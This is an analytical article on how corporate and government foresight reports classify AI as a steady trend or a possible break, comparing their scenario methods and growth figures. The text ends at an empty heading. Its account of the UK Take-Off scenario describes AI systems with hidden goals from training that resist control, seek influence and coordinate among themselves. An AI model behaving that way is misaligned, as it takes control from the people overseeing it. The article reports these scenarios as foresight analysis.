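# AI in strategy documents: a continuing trend or a possible break

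## What do foresight writers mean by a trend and by a break?

Strategic foresight is organised work on possible futures, meant to improve decisions people take now. Governments, companies and think tanks publish reports on the forces they expect to shape the coming decades. Population ageing and climate change appear in most of these reports, and artificial intelligence (AI) now appears beside them. Foresight writers disagree about how to classify AI. Some describe it as one more steady trend, and others as an open uncertainty. A few prepare for a break with the past, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work.

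The practice has military roots. In the late 1950s, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, described the conditions in which new weapons systems would have to perform, according to the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of 52 works on whether such exercises help. The oil company Shell developed its own version in the 1970s, which most practitioners still follow.

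### How foresight teams build a report

Foresight writers ask what could happen, including changes to the system being studied, and usually describe several futures without choosing among them. Forecasters typically project historical trends forward. The British Government Office for Science (2024) points out in *The Futures Toolkit* that forecasting models rest on a fixed view of how a system works, so they become less reliable over long periods as the system changes.

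The toolkit describes a common sequence of work. Staff first scan journals, newspapers and blogs for signs of change and write a one-page note on each. Ten people who write one note a week have 60 after six weeks. A workshop then turns the notes into a list of forces and charts each one by importance and certainty, which determines how it is handled. Officials act at once on forces that are important and certain. Forces that are important but uncertain go into scenarios, which are consistent descriptions of possible futures. The team monitors uncertain forces that are less important and sets the rest aside. Finally, it tests its policies against every scenario.

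Two teams can therefore agree that AI matters enormously and still handle it quite differently. A team that thinks the outcome is clear will treat AI as a planning assumption, while one that thinks the outcome is open will treat it as a question that divides one scenario from another.

To write the scenarios, a team usually picks the two forces it considers most important and most uncertain, and crosses them to make a grid of four worlds. An example in the Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) crosses "the UK leads or follows in innovation" with "nations are open or closed". *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop and colleagues, 2007) observed that this grid had become the default for consultants and their clients, although many other techniques existed. Some organisations start from a list of shocks instead. The OECD's *Strategic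 Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy* offers 25 possible disruptions for 2030 to 2050 and describes them as hypothetical developments, "not predictions".

There is little evidence that any of this improves decisions. The European Environment Agency found only one study that compared the performance of organisations with and without scenario planning. The study covered British water suppliers and IT consultancies. Those that used scenarios tended to have higher profits, and the link was clearer among the consultancies, but this may be because well-run firms are more inclined to plan.

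### The vocabulary

The word *megatrend* comes from the American writer John Naisbitt, whose 1982 book *Megatrends* described ten new directions in American life, including the move from an industrial to an information society. The word now covers changes across the whole world. Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, defines a megatrend in *Megatrends 2026* as "a general trend and a broad trajectory of change encompassing multiple phenomena", and adds that such changes evolve slowly and are widely recognised. Sitra places AI under its theme of technology and the economy. A sudden event cannot be a megatrend by this definition, so writers who list AI as one are using a format made for gradual change, even if they go on to say that AI is developing quickly.

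A *driver of change* is a force that a report treats as a cause of several trends. Cheaper computing, for example, could drive both the spread of AI and the growth of data centres. The Government Office for Science uses the term differently, calling a trend a driver once it affects the policy area in question. A *critical uncertainty* is a factor that a team judges both very important and very hard to predict. Teams use these factors as the axes of the scenario grid.

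*Weak signals* are early, fragmentary signs of a change that may turn out to be large. Igor Ansoff, a scholar of business strategy, gave the idea its standard form in a 1975 article, where he urged companies to start responding to strategic surprises while information about them was still incomplete. Most weak signals lead nowhere, and people who scan for them have little besides intuition to tell which ones matter.

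A *wild card* is an event that seems unlikely but would have a very large effect. Three research institutes, in Copenhagen, France and the United States, introduced this definition in 1992. Van 't Klooster and Haasnoot (2020) contrast searching for wild cards, which begins outside the dominant ways of seeing a system, with monitoring uncertainties that planners already know about. Planners in the Dutch delta, for instance, track sea level and how often alarms sound to close the storm surge barriers. The futurist Marcus Barber has objected to picturing a wild card as a single great shock, because a chain of smaller events can also overwhelm an organisation.

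Unlike the other terms, "wild card" is defined partly by low probability. Calling AGI a wild card therefore means judging it unlikely, even in a report that otherwise gives no odds.

### Three kinds of break

Foresight writers use the word *discontinuity* loosely. *Global Discontinuity* (2023), an article on environmental scenarios, lists tipping points, surprises, "black swans" and wild cards as related terms. It reserves *discontinuity* for a lasting shift in the structure of a system, not a disturbance after which the system returns to its old path. For a question about trends, it helps to use a more measurable definition, in which a discontinuity, or break, is a change far outside what anyone would have predicted by extending the earlier trend. Such a change can take three forms.

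In a *level jump*, a measure suddenly reaches a value that the trend would have reached only many years later. In a *change of slope*, the measure starts to grow at a clearly different rate, without a jump. A *threshold effect* is an abrupt consequence of a smooth change. For example, the sea may rise by the same few millimetres every year, but the first storm tide to overtop a dyke floods the town behind it. Studying the sea-level curve alone would not reveal this break, because the break is in the consequences.

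To see the differences, suppose a measure starts at 1 today and doubles every seven months, a pace similar to some measurements of AI progress. The table shows its value over five years, alongside a plan that adds the first year's gain again each year and two versions of the series that break after year two.

| Years from now | Smooth doubling every 7 months | Plan that repeats the first year's gain | Thousandfold jump just after year 2 | Doubling every 4 months after year 2 |
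|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 5.6 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 35 | 7.8 | 35,000 | 86 |
| 4 | 116 | 10.1 | 116,000 | 690 |
| 5 | 380 | 12.4 | 380,000 | 5,500 |

The smooth column contains no break. On a logarithmic chart, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, it is a straight line. Even so, the planner who expected 12 after five years finds 380, about 31 times as much. Suppose that something important happens when the measure passes 100, and that the planner reviews the plan once a year. At the third review the measure is 35, which looks well short of 100, but by the fourth it has already passed 100. A steady trend can make a five-year plan badly wrong, so describing AI as a continuing trend is no reason to expect a decade without major disruption.

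On the same chart, the level jump is a vertical step, after which the line continues at its old angle. One way to express the jump's size is in years of progress skipped, here nearly six. By this measure, a jump of the same size is a smaller break in a faster trend. A sudden doubling would skip seven months of this series, but 23 years of one that grows by 3 per cent a year.

A change of slope is a bend in the line, and observers can easily miss it at first. When the doubling time falls from seven months to four, the measure is only about 25 per cent above the old trend after three months, a gap that noisy data could hide. After three years, it is more than fourteen times what the old trend would have given.

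### A break in what, measured against what?

People who argue about whether AI will bring a break are often looking at different curves. At least three are in play.

One curve plots capability, meaning what AI systems can do, against the amount of computation developers use on them. Another plots capability against calendar time. Developers care about both, but planners mostly need the second because budgets and laws are tied to calendar dates. The third curve plots effects on society, such as output, employment or accidents, over time.

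A break in one of these need not appear in the others. Imagine that a test score rises by ten points with every tenfold increase in computing power. If developers increase their computing power tenfold every two years, the score climbs five points a year. If investors then pay for a tenfold increase every year, the score climbs ten points a year. The slope changes when the score is plotted against time, but not when it is plotted against computing power. A break can also appear only in the plot against computing power. A better algorithm might suddenly raise the score for a given amount of computing power in the same year that a chip shortage slows the growth in computing power, leaving the plot against time almost unchanged.

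AI's effects on society may not follow the same pattern as its capabilities. Employers may ignore a system that gets a task right nine times in ten, then all adopt it at once when its error rate falls low enough that no human needs to check its work. In that case, smooth progress would have an abrupt effect. A leap in capability can also take years to change how a hospital or a ministry works, because people first have to revise contracts, rules and habits. A claim such as "AI progress is continuous" is therefore incomplete until its author says which quantity is meant and what yardstick is used.

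### How often scenario studies include breaks

"The future shocks" (2005), by Philip van Notten, Ann Sleegers and Marjolein van Asselt, compared 22 scenario studies. According to the European Environment Agency's summary of the results, only 11 included a discontinuity, although scenarios are supposed to be where foresight deals with breaks. Seven of those 11 were exploratory exercises meant to raise awareness, and the other four were meant to help their audience see where it could influence the future. Ten came from group discussion and qualitative judgement, and one from a formal procedure. No study based on a computer model included a discontinuity.

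Twenty-two studies are a small sample, and all of them are more than twenty years old, so the figure of one half is a poor guide to current practice. The association with method is more informative. An American commission on national security also examined 20 scenario studies in 1999 and found that they tended to extend current concerns and seldom explored startling developments. Van Notten similarly concluded in a doctoral thesis, *Writing on the Wall* (2005), that scenario writers do not routinely consider discontinuity. Yet breaks are common in history. The thesis recalls that 25 years earlier few Europeans would have predicted the collapse of communism, a reunited Germany or a single currency. It also warns against the opposite error of treating a run of recent shocks as proof that shocks have become more frequent.

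A team that builds four scenarios from two main forces checks each one for internal consistency. The management scholars Postma and Liebl argued in 2005 that this check tends to rule out surprising or paradoxical developments as logically impossible. They suggested building scenarios from many trends instead, or starting from an unlikely future and asking what would have to happen to bring it about.

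Computer models have a related weakness. Their builders fit equations to past data and run them forward, so the results necessarily continue the past pattern. Raskin and Swart (2020), in *Excluded futures*, call this a "continuity bias" and attribute it partly to political pressure on analysts to stay within the outcomes that decision-makers find acceptable. *Global Discontinuity* gives four causes: a belief that the world changes gradually, scientists' reluctance to speculate, the need for agreement among cautious governments, and the convenience of smooth mathematics. Its example is the emissions scenarios that the United Nations' climate panel published in 2000, which explicitly left out "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios. The list is based on its authors' experience, not on a count, and they are campaigning for a change of practice, but it fits the pattern that van Notten, Sleegers and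 van Asselt found.

Foresight writers can have respectable reasons for leaving breaks out. They could imagine endless shocks, so they have to choose among them. Some modellers hope that surprises average out over long periods and leave a smoother trend, and sometimes they do. Managers may also reject a scenario containing a threat they have no workable way to respond to. But these reasons apply to breaks in general and have very little to do with AI in particular. When a report contains no sudden advance in AI, its writers may have considered the possibility and dismissed it, or their method may have excluded it before anyone considered it.

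### Four questions for classifying a report

Reports of every kind use adjectives such as "transformative", so a reader learns more from a report's structure than from its adjectives. The reader can examine that structure by asking four questions.

1. Where does AI sit in the structure? It may be a chapter in a list of megatrends, a driver behind several of them, an axis of the scenario grid, or a wild card in a box at the end. The place shows whether the authors ask their readers to assume a path for AI, to prepare for several, or merely to bear one in mind.

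2. Does any scenario contain AI that exceeds people at most cognitive work? AI can be a critical uncertainty in a narrow sense. An axis that runs from slow to fast adoption of existing tools puts AI at the centre of the exercise and leaves AGI out of all four worlds.

3. What time horizon does the report use? Authors who look five years ahead may omit AGI because they expect it later, whereas its absence from a report on the 2050s is a much stronger statement. The date of writing counts as well. If a team takes two years to go from its first workshop to print, a measure that doubles every seven months has meanwhile grown elevenfold.

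4. Does the report give probabilities? The Shell tradition argues against them. A 2007 American government review of climate scenarios, which the European Environment Agency summarises, found them most useful where a few numerical variables separate the scenarios and the readers are many and diverse, and less useful for rich narratives written for a small group. Public reports on AI often combine rich narratives with a large and mixed readership, so the advice pulls both ways. Leaving the odds out has a cost, because vivid detail makes a story more believable even though each added detail makes it less likely. A reader who meets AGI in one scenario out of four cannot tell whether the authors think it has one chance in three or one in a thousand.

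## How do corporate outlooks classify AI?

Companies publish outlooks to guide clients, investors or their own managers, and the documents also serve as advertising. They are weak evidence about where AI is heading, but they show what large organisations consider sensible to plan for. AI features prominently in the outlooks for 2026 from EY (an accounting and consulting firm), BlackRock (the world's largest asset manager), Shell and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). BCG describes a much larger AI boom than Shell does.

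### Where AI sits in each report

EY's *Futures Reimagined*, the firm's megatrends report for 2026 and beyond, opens by calling change "nonlinear", meaning that it comes in bursts, as when technologies improve gradually and then leap ahead. EY thinks such tipping points now come more often. On the next page, however, it lists technology, demographics, sustainability and geopolitics as four "primary forces" that are "evergreen and continuously evolving". Megatrends arise where these forces meet. EY admits the next megatrend is hard to foresee, but adds that "it's easier to see where trends in demographics or technology are headed".

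EY therefore treats AI as a driver of change and places it in the part of its scheme that it considers most predictable. A predictable trend could still cause a sudden change once it crosses a threshold, but EY places its tipping points in the technologies themselves, so it is odd for EY to tell readers that technology's direction is easy to see.

BlackRock's *2026 Global Outlook* (2025) describes what it calls "mega forces" as "the new anchor of the economy", which sounds like the language of steady trends. On a slide headed "Growth breakout now conceivable", however, BlackRock notes that US growth has kept to a 2 per cent trend for over 150 years and suggests that AI-driven innovation could lift it higher. The slide's chart plots output per person since 1870 against a line rising by 1.9 per cent a year. Total output grew faster because the population also grew. A lasting rise in growth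 per person would change the slope of the trend.

BlackRock's midyear edition, *Scarcity vs. abundance* (2026), goes further, saying that AI now "raises the prospect of a permanent growth breakout by accelerating innovation itself". Before that can happen, data centre construction has to compete for scarce power, chips, labour and capital. BlackRock also drops the usual central forecast with a margin of error. It argues that investors face several "incompatible regimes" and have to take a position on six "big calls", two of which are AI-led growth and the cost of AI. In foresight terms, BlackRock has started to treat AI as a critical uncertainty, although it still uses the phrase "mega forces".

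Shell has gone furthest in building this uncertainty into its scenarios. *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025) added a third scenario, Surge, to two published in 2023. In Surge, AI raises productivity and starts a new wave of economic growth. Shell (2025) explained that this scenario let the team explore a world in which AI "begins to reshape society". In Archipelagos, worries about borders, trade and resources hold technology back. Horizon starts from the goal of net-zero emissions by 2050 and works out what reaching it would take. *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) kept Surge and made Archipelagos gloomier in response to continuing conflicts and geopolitical tension. People use AI in all three scenarios, so Shell treats its spread as given but leaves open how strongly it will affect the economy.

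At BCG's research institute, Lang, Iny and colleagues (2026) analysed more than a hundred megatrends for *Beyond Tomorrow* and kept the 20 they thought would matter most by 2050. They regard demographic change as fairly inevitable and technological development as open. For each open trend they wrote several possible endpoints, then combined the endpoints into four consistent scenarios. AI dominates one of these, AI Abundance.

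### How capable the AI becomes

EY's chapter on the "human-machine hybrid" opens with a prediction, which it credits to John von Neumann in 1945, that people would one day build machines more intelligent than themselves. It then turns to what it calls "a more nuanced crossroads". Sinclair Schuller, who leads EY's responsible AI work in the Americas, expects AI to outperform human strategic analysis "in bounded domains". The chapter's examples include setting prices and coordinating logistics, and it argues that senior human experts will become more valuable as AI takes over these tasks. In the most advanced company EY imagines, more than 90 per cent of operations run autonomously, while people provide strategic guidance, creativity and ethical oversight.

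None of EY's four chapters on organisation, human capability, productivity and talent describes AI that exceeds people at most cognitive work. The firm does include radical forecasts on other subjects. The same report cites the biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey and others, who see a 50 per cent chance that by the mid-to-late 2030s medicine will lengthen life expectancy faster than people age.

Shell treats AI more like a conventional productivity boom. *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (Wood, 2025), a set of slides for Shell, calculates GDP as output per worker multiplied by the number of workers. AI raises the first number and, by displacing some people from work, lowers the second. If it raised output per worker by 20 per cent and displaced 5 per cent of workers, for example, GDP would rise by 14 per cent. This arithmetic suits AI that makes workers more productive, but it is less useful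 for AI that could replace most of them, because output would then depend very little on how many people had jobs. *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (Wood, 2026) attributes Surge's growth to the automation of white-collar processes and to changes in how consumers shop.

BlackRock's phrase "accelerating innovation itself" is vague. It could describe AI that helps researchers search the literature or AI that does the research. The two would probably have very different effects on growth, but an investor deciding how much to put into power stations over the next year can postpone the question.

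Lang and colleagues describe AI that is much closer to AGI. In AI Abundance, some firms consist entirely of AI agents and have no human employees. Expertise no longer earns a higher wage in many professions, and the remaining jobs are mostly in care, manual trades and supervising AI. Workers average about 1,600 hours a year, down from 2,100 in 2025.

Yet the same report leaves AGI out of its four scenarios. It puts AGI in a chapter on "black swan" events, as a possible trigger of the Singularity, which Lang and colleagues define as the point at which AI exceeds human reasoning and begins to improve itself rapidly without people. The chapter lists ten such shocks, including a war in space, a cure for ageing and a pathogen that infects 90 per cent of humanity. Another, AI agents and robots "replacing most human labor", differs little from the AI Abundance scenario, in which AI and robots have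 already "displaced much of what people used to do".

BCG says it left these shocks out because it considers them unlikely and "incompatible with business planning". But the difficulty of planning for a world with AGI does not make such a world less likely. Lang and colleagues offer no separate argument about the odds of AGI, so readers cannot tell how much of the decision was based on a forecast and how much on convenience. Their method may also have played a part, since they relied on the kind of consistency check that Postma and Liebl criticised.

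### How large a break the growth figures imply

A GDP difference several decades away can sound larger than it is. According to *Surge of Optimism in Shell's Scenario*, an online summary of the 2025 edition, the world economy in Surge is about 15 per cent larger by 2060 than in the alternatives. Over the 35 years from 2025, that is a difference of about 0.4 percentage points in annual growth (the 35th root of 1.15, minus one). An economy growing by 2 per cent a year doubles over that period, while one growing by 2.4 per cent reaches 2.3 times its starting size. At these rates, the slower-growing world would reach Surge's 2060 output in 2067.

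A second figure is at least consistent with this. C3 News Mag's *Which Way Forward*, published by an American conservative climate group, puts the gap at nearly $45 trillion without naming the year. If that is 15 per cent of output in the other scenarios, their output would be about $300 trillion.

Shell's other assumptions make the AI effect look even smaller. In Shell (2026), world growth in Horizon is between 2.5 and 3 per cent a year for the rest of the 2020s, then falls to just below 2 per cent for the rest of the century. Adding 0.4 percentage points to that path gives an average of roughly 2.5 per cent a year to 2060. This figure is approximate because it combines numbers from two editions, but it suggests that AI in Surge mostly prevents a slowdown, keeping world growth at about the rate Shell already assumes for the next few years.

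In the Archipelagos scenario, the economy is about 8 per cent smaller in 2050 than in Horizon, a loss of about 0.33 percentage points of growth a year. Shell's team has therefore given AI and trade friction roughly equal and opposite effects on growth. The company says its scenarios should stretch managers to consider "even events that may only be remotely possible", but Surge does not stretch them very far on economic growth.

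The table converts the other reports' figures in the same way. EY gives two estimates on the same page without reconciling them. It attributes the 3.5 per cent figure to the market researcher IDC.

| Report | AI's effect on output | Period | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY, generative AI | World GDP 1.5 to 3% higher by 2033 | 7 years from 2026 | 0.2 to 0.4 points |
| EY, all AI | World GDP 3.5% higher by 2030 | 4 years from 2026 | 0.9 points |
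| Shell, Surge | World GDP about 15% higher by 2060 | 35 years from 2025 | 0.4 points |
| Lang and colleagues, AI Abundance | World growth of 5.0% a year, against 3.4% over the past 25 years | 25 years from 2025 | 1.6 points |
| BlackRock | US growth above its 2% trend | Permanent | No figure |

Of the scenarios here, only BCG's has a number that would break the historical record, with the world economy growing by 5.0 per cent a year. The fastest growth over any 25-year period since 1850 was 4.8 per cent a year, in the period ending in 1975. At 5.0 per cent, output in 2050 would be 3.4 times today's, compared with 2.3 times if growth stayed at 3.4 per cent. Rapid population growth contributed to the postwar boom, whereas Lang and colleagues rely on productivity. In their scenario, output per hour in rich countries rises by 5.7 per cent a year, up from 2.0 per cent, which would quadruple it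 by 2050.

BlackRock's breakout could be larger or smaller than any of these. If US output per person began to grow by 3 per cent a year instead of 1.9, it would be about 1 per cent above the old trend after one year and about 11 per cent above it after ten. An ordinary upswing could also produce the one-year gap.

### Time horizons and odds

BlackRock's tactical advice covers the next six to twelve months, and its clients can change most of their holdings quickly. The absence of AGI from that advice is therefore weak evidence of what the firm expects in the 2030s. EY describes three stages leading to the autonomous company it forecasts but gives no dates for them, so the forecast is almost impossible to check.

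Shell's scenarios run to 2100 and BCG's to 2050. Leaving out AI more capable than people over such long periods is a substantial forecast, even if unintended. Shell's exploratory scenarios cover what the company finds plausible. In one of them, Surge, AI enters "a new technocratic era" after a boost from quantum computing in the 2030s, but this adds only 0.4 percentage points to annual growth up to 2060.

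None of the four firms publishes a probability for AGI alongside these classifications. BlackRock calls faster growth "conceivable". EY grades its scenarios as possible, plausible or probable, without numbers. BCG goes further and calls the Singularity a low-probability event, but without a number a board cannot judge whether the risk is large enough to prepare for.

### Commercial reasons for each framing

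Each firm's framing suits its business. The connection is an inference from what the firms sell and does not show that anyone wrote in bad faith.

EY earns fees by helping organisations to change. Turbulence gives clients a reason to seek help, and that help seems worth buying if they can foresee where technology is heading. EY reports that the share of executives surprised by political risks "most or all of the time" rose from 1 per cent in 2021 to 35 per cent in 2025, and its chapters list actions for leaders to take now. AI that outperformed people at most cognitive work would be harder to fit into this offer, because it would threaten the professional judgement that EY sells.

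BlackRock earns fees on the money it manages. If AI's effects were certain, a client could buy a cheap index fund and wait. The possibility of several incompatible futures strengthens the case for active management, which BlackRock recommends along with infrastructure and selected private credit. The midyear outlook's executive sponsors include the president of Global Infrastructure Partners and a co-president of HPS Investment Partners, a private-credit firm. BlackRock owns both firms. Its main AI recommendation, investing in power, memory and chips, also suits a firm that does not want to bet on a particular future, because AI needs them whichever developer wins.

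Shell sells oil and gas, and its Surge scenario describes a world that needs more energy. Demand for both fuels is higher in the shorter term, although emissions still reach net zero in 2080. Shell adds that oil and gas need continued investment in every scenario. Presenting the AI boom as a scenario lets the company explore these consequences without forecasting them, and Shell warns investors not to rely on the scenarios when deciding whether to buy its shares. Commercial interest cannot fully explain the scenarios, however, because Shell also publishes Horizon, in which the world moves away from fossil fuels much faster.

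BCG sells strategy, so it has a reason to prefer futures in which strategy is possible. Even in the AI Abundance scenario, which has record growth and companies without employees, executives still have competitors to study and regulators to influence. If AI made the important decisions, executives would have less to do and BCG would have less to advise them on.

### Is "megatrend" an empty label?

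In 2013, Victoria von Groddeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz argued that megatrends are "empty signifiers", a term from political theory for words that can unite many groups because they have no fixed meaning. Critics of the trend industry can therefore object that if almost any development qualifies as a megatrend, managers learn nothing from the label about how fast AI will develop or what it will do.

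The reports support the complaint. Sitra uses "megatrend" only for slow, widely recognised changes. EY defines megatrends as "global, cross-sector scenarios", which extends the word to possible futures. Lang and colleagues include trends whose outcome by 2050 they consider wide open. The definitions differ on whether the direction of change is settled, which is what a planner most needs to know.

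The defence of a vague word is that it can give a large company's departments, which differ in expertise, budgets and time horizons, the common heading they need before they can discuss a subject. The finance director and the head of research may disagree about what AI will do, but a shared label lets both put the topic on their agendas. It also helps the company talk to suppliers and investors who have read similar reports. A precise definition might put some of these people off before the discussion started.

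This defence works at the start of a planning process but fails later. Once a company has to decide how many graduates to hire or how long a lease to sign, differences in what people mean by the label begin to matter. One department may expect an assistant that saves each employee a few hours a week, while another is preparing for competitors with no employees. Both can approve a strategy paper that calls AI a megatrend without learning from it that they disagree.

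## How do government and intergovernmental reports classify AI?

Two parts of the British government classify AI differently. The Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) lists growing dependence on AI as one of 22 global trends. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) treats the speed of AI progress as an open question and explores it in five scenarios. Reports from other public bodies take one approach or the other. Those that list AI as a trend usually cover everything a government might worry about, often decades ahead, while those that treat its pace as uncertain cover only AI and look only as far as 2030.

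### AI as one trend among many

The UK Ministry of Defence has published *Global Strategic Trends* since 2003 to inform long-term military planning, and the seventh edition looks ahead to 2055. It names six drivers of change: competition between powers, population, climate, technology, the economy and energy, and inequality. AI comes under technology, last in a list that includes sensors, data storage and processing power. Beneath the drivers are 22 trends that the ministry says "can be observed today". The eighth is "Societies and economies will become increasingly automated and artificial intelligence-dependent." All 22 trends contain the word "will", although the ministry starts from the premise that nobody can predict the future.

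The UK Ministry of Defence deals with uncertainty separately, in five "pathways" to a new world order. These differ in whether states keep their power or lose it to companies, cities and other groups, and in whether these actors cooperate or compete. In one pathway, climate shocks, organised crime and a pandemic push states to work together. In another, China builds a Eurasian bloc that grows into a new order. AI does not appear in the ministry's summaries of any of the five. Each has a list of signs to watch for, and those about civilian technology mostly concern who regulates it and who sets its standards. An official who tests a plan against the pathways therefore considers five versions of world politics but only one path for AI.

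The full version, *GST 7* (2024), runs to more than 440 pages, about four of which cover AI. It says that AI will probably surpass people at image-based tasks by 2030, and that by 2055 language software might be helping to break down barriers between societies. It also calls AI that writes its own code or develops itself "not an implausible development". Many writers on AI fear or hope that such a system could improve itself faster and faster. The ministry's examples of what such AI might bring are personalised computer games, virtual space holidays and jobs in virtual worlds. The AI section does not discuss AGI by name, though the report's closing chapter warns that unrestricted competition to develop AI could create risks with far-reaching global consequences.

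The timing of the research may partly explain this. The bibliography of *GST 7* lists 40 supporting papers, written between 2019 and 2023, on subjects as specific as Mongolia's future and solid waste management. A few deal with automation, data or information technology, but none has AI in its title. Most of the papers date from 2022 or earlier, before ChatGPT's release made AI a central concern for governments.

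There is also a practical reason to hold AI steady in a report this broad. Even if each of the 22 trends had only two possible outcomes, there would be more than four million combinations. A team covering migration, nuclear weapons and sea levels must fix most of its variables to explore a few, and a defence ministry will naturally choose to explore the balance of power.

Sitra, whose definition of a megatrend excludes sudden events, makes AI the lead topic in one of the four themes of its 2026 review. Under this theme, it asks how Finns will learn to use AI and how AI will affect research, education and public decision-making over the next ten years. It does not ask how capable AI will become, although the theme's heading, also the title of Sitra's *Artificial intelligence is transforming the foundations of society*, seems to announce a break. This focus suits Finland, which has far more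 influence over how its schools use AI than over the next AI models developed in California or China. As Sitra admits, the country has not been at the forefront of developing AI and hopes to lead in applying AI responsibly.

Sitra also covers breaks, but separately from its main scheme. Its workshop pack, *Megatrend cards 2026*, now includes wild cards, while the review covers only gradual change.

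The US National Intelligence Council published the American equivalent, *Global Trends 2040*, in 2021. The report names four structural forces (population, environment, economics and technology) and discusses AI under technology. Like the British ministry's report, it presents five scenarios about world politics. These differ in how severe global problems become, how states and other actors deal with one another, and what governments prioritize. "Runaway AI" appears in a short passage on existential risks, alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The report describes such events as unlikely, hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for.

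These lists also draw on one another. Cardiff University's *Global Megatrends and the Implications for our Futures* uses trend reports by governments, international bodies and academics to produce a list of 25 trends, one of which is "AI-Enabled Transformation". Such a synthesis can show that AI is on every list, but it cannot recover possibilities that the original lists left out. A reader could easily mistake the repetition for independent confirmation that AI is a steady trend.

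### Superintelligence as an unlikely bet

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Future Operating Environments 2040*, a follow-up published in March 2026 for the people who design Britain's armed forces, reuses the six drivers and the five pathways but says much more about advanced AI. The ministry now considers a move from AGI to "artificial super intelligence" to be "feasible by 2040". It also describes how human control might weaken if AI verifiably outperforms people. A person now approves each decision, but might later only supervise, then only start the process, and in some circumstances have no part in it.

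The ministry sorts its conclusions into three groups. "Good bets" are features that appeared in all the futures it examined, "probable bets" appeared in many of them, and "high impact, low probability" bets are unlikely but would have profound consequences. The ministry classifies a growing role for AI in military decisions as a good bet. Its high impact, low probability bets include superintelligence that replaces AGI and that some actors adopt before others, war throughout space, megacities with their own military power, and a world in which states respect international law.

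Something can be both "feasible" and "unlikely". The ministry based its grades on features common to the five pathways, which differ in their geopolitics but do not cover different rates of AI progress. A feature found in all five is robust to changes in world politics. But counting pathways cannot show whether superintelligence is likely, because none of them was designed to vary what superintelligence depends on, such as computing power, algorithms and investment. The low grade must therefore rest on a separate judgement, which the ministry does not explain.

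The ministry does not grade AGI. It lists superintelligence replacing AGI as unlikely, and this wording implies that AGI will already exist. If the ministry expects AGI before 2040, that is a much bigger claim than most of its good bets, yet it appears on none of the three lists. The ministry may have just worded the entry carelessly.

### How the Government Office for Science built its scenarios

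The Government Office for Science wrote its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025. By then it considered the evidence out of date, so it prepared a new set with the science ministry and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The new set came out in June 2026.

The 2023 team consulted more than 70 experts and chose five critical uncertainties: AI's capability, who has access to it, its safety, how widely people use it, and geopolitics. The team described two extreme outcomes for each in 2030, which gives 32 possible worlds, far too many for a workshop.

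To reduce the number of worlds, the team used general morphological analysis, a technique for testing each outcome against every other and discarding combinations that do not make sense together. For example, if the experts decided that very capable AI and very low use cannot coexist, that would remove eight of the 32 worlds, because the other three uncertainties could still vary freely (2 × 2 × 2). The team discarded 19 worlds and kept 13, which would have taken at least three such decisions if it only ruled out pairs. Experts then voted for the five of these that they found most diverse and informative.

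This method covers more uncertainties than a grid of four scenarios and records why each discarded scenario was ruled out, but its results are only as good as the judgements about which conditions are compatible. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be used more widely. It adds that laws, costs or organisational habits could keep use low even if capability were high. A strict consistency check could easily have eliminated this plausible scenario. The vote is a further filter, because the scenarios that experts find informative may not be likely.

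For the 2026 edition, the office separated job losses from how widely people use AI, which raised the number of uncertainties to six. Two outcomes for each would give 64 worlds. But the office describes the elimination and the vote only for the 2023 set. In 2026 it rewrote the evidence and all the narratives, kept many of the earlier themes, and added one new scenario, Augmented Growth, to better balance risks and opportunities. The current five scenarios therefore come partly from a systematic search and partly from later editing.

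The office groups them into three trajectories, according to whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030.

| Scenario | Trajectory | AI's abilities in 2030 | Other developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slowed | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited use, small economic gains, most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | Slowed | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Models that anyone can download nearly match the best ones, and misuse spreads |
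| Augmented Growth | Continued | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work, and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | Continued | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Many office workers lose their jobs, and profits go largely overseas |
| Take-Off | Taken off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The US and China race, and some AI systems resist control |

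Take-Off is a break by almost any standard. From 2029 the leading systems outperform experts, and decades of scientific advances arrive within years. The United States controls access to these systems, with China close behind, and both neglect safety to move faster. The systems accidentally acquired hidden goals during training that lead them to resist control and seek influence. By 2030 they have significant control over critical systems and can coordinate with one another.

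In the office's scheme, however, both "continued" scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, already fit the definition of AGI. In both, AI can automate most tasks that a person working remotely could do. Three of the five scenarios, these two and Take-Off, thus include AGI by 2030, and in the first two it results from the existing trend continuing rather than from a break.

The office distinguishes the trajectories by comparing AI with people at various kinds of task, so officials can read about AGI in the scenario called Augmented Growth without realising it. The UK government gave a reason for this approach in an earlier paper on frontier AI. It noted the growing debate about whether and when AGI might arrive, but argued that a model's risks and opportunities come from its capabilities. Focusing on capabilities also avoids a dispute over definitions.

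The office scores each uncertainty from one to five, and even a capability score of one means AI that is substantially better than the systems of mid-2026. In the Slow Burn scenario, progress slows only after 2028. By 2030 AI writes nearly all computer code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity, though it still struggles with open-ended work and needs occasional human help. Progress does not stop in 2026 in any of the scenarios. The office therefore treats continued improvement as a trend, lists it among its key findings, and treats only its speed as uncertain.

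The two slow scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, have the same capability score, but there is far more damage in Open Frontier because powerful models are available to almost anyone and attackers outpace defenders. In looking ahead to 2040, the office also suggests that slower progress in the 2020s could leave institutions more exposed to a sudden breakthrough later, since developers would keep searching for new designs while everyone else stopped paying attention.

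### The OECD's four scenarios

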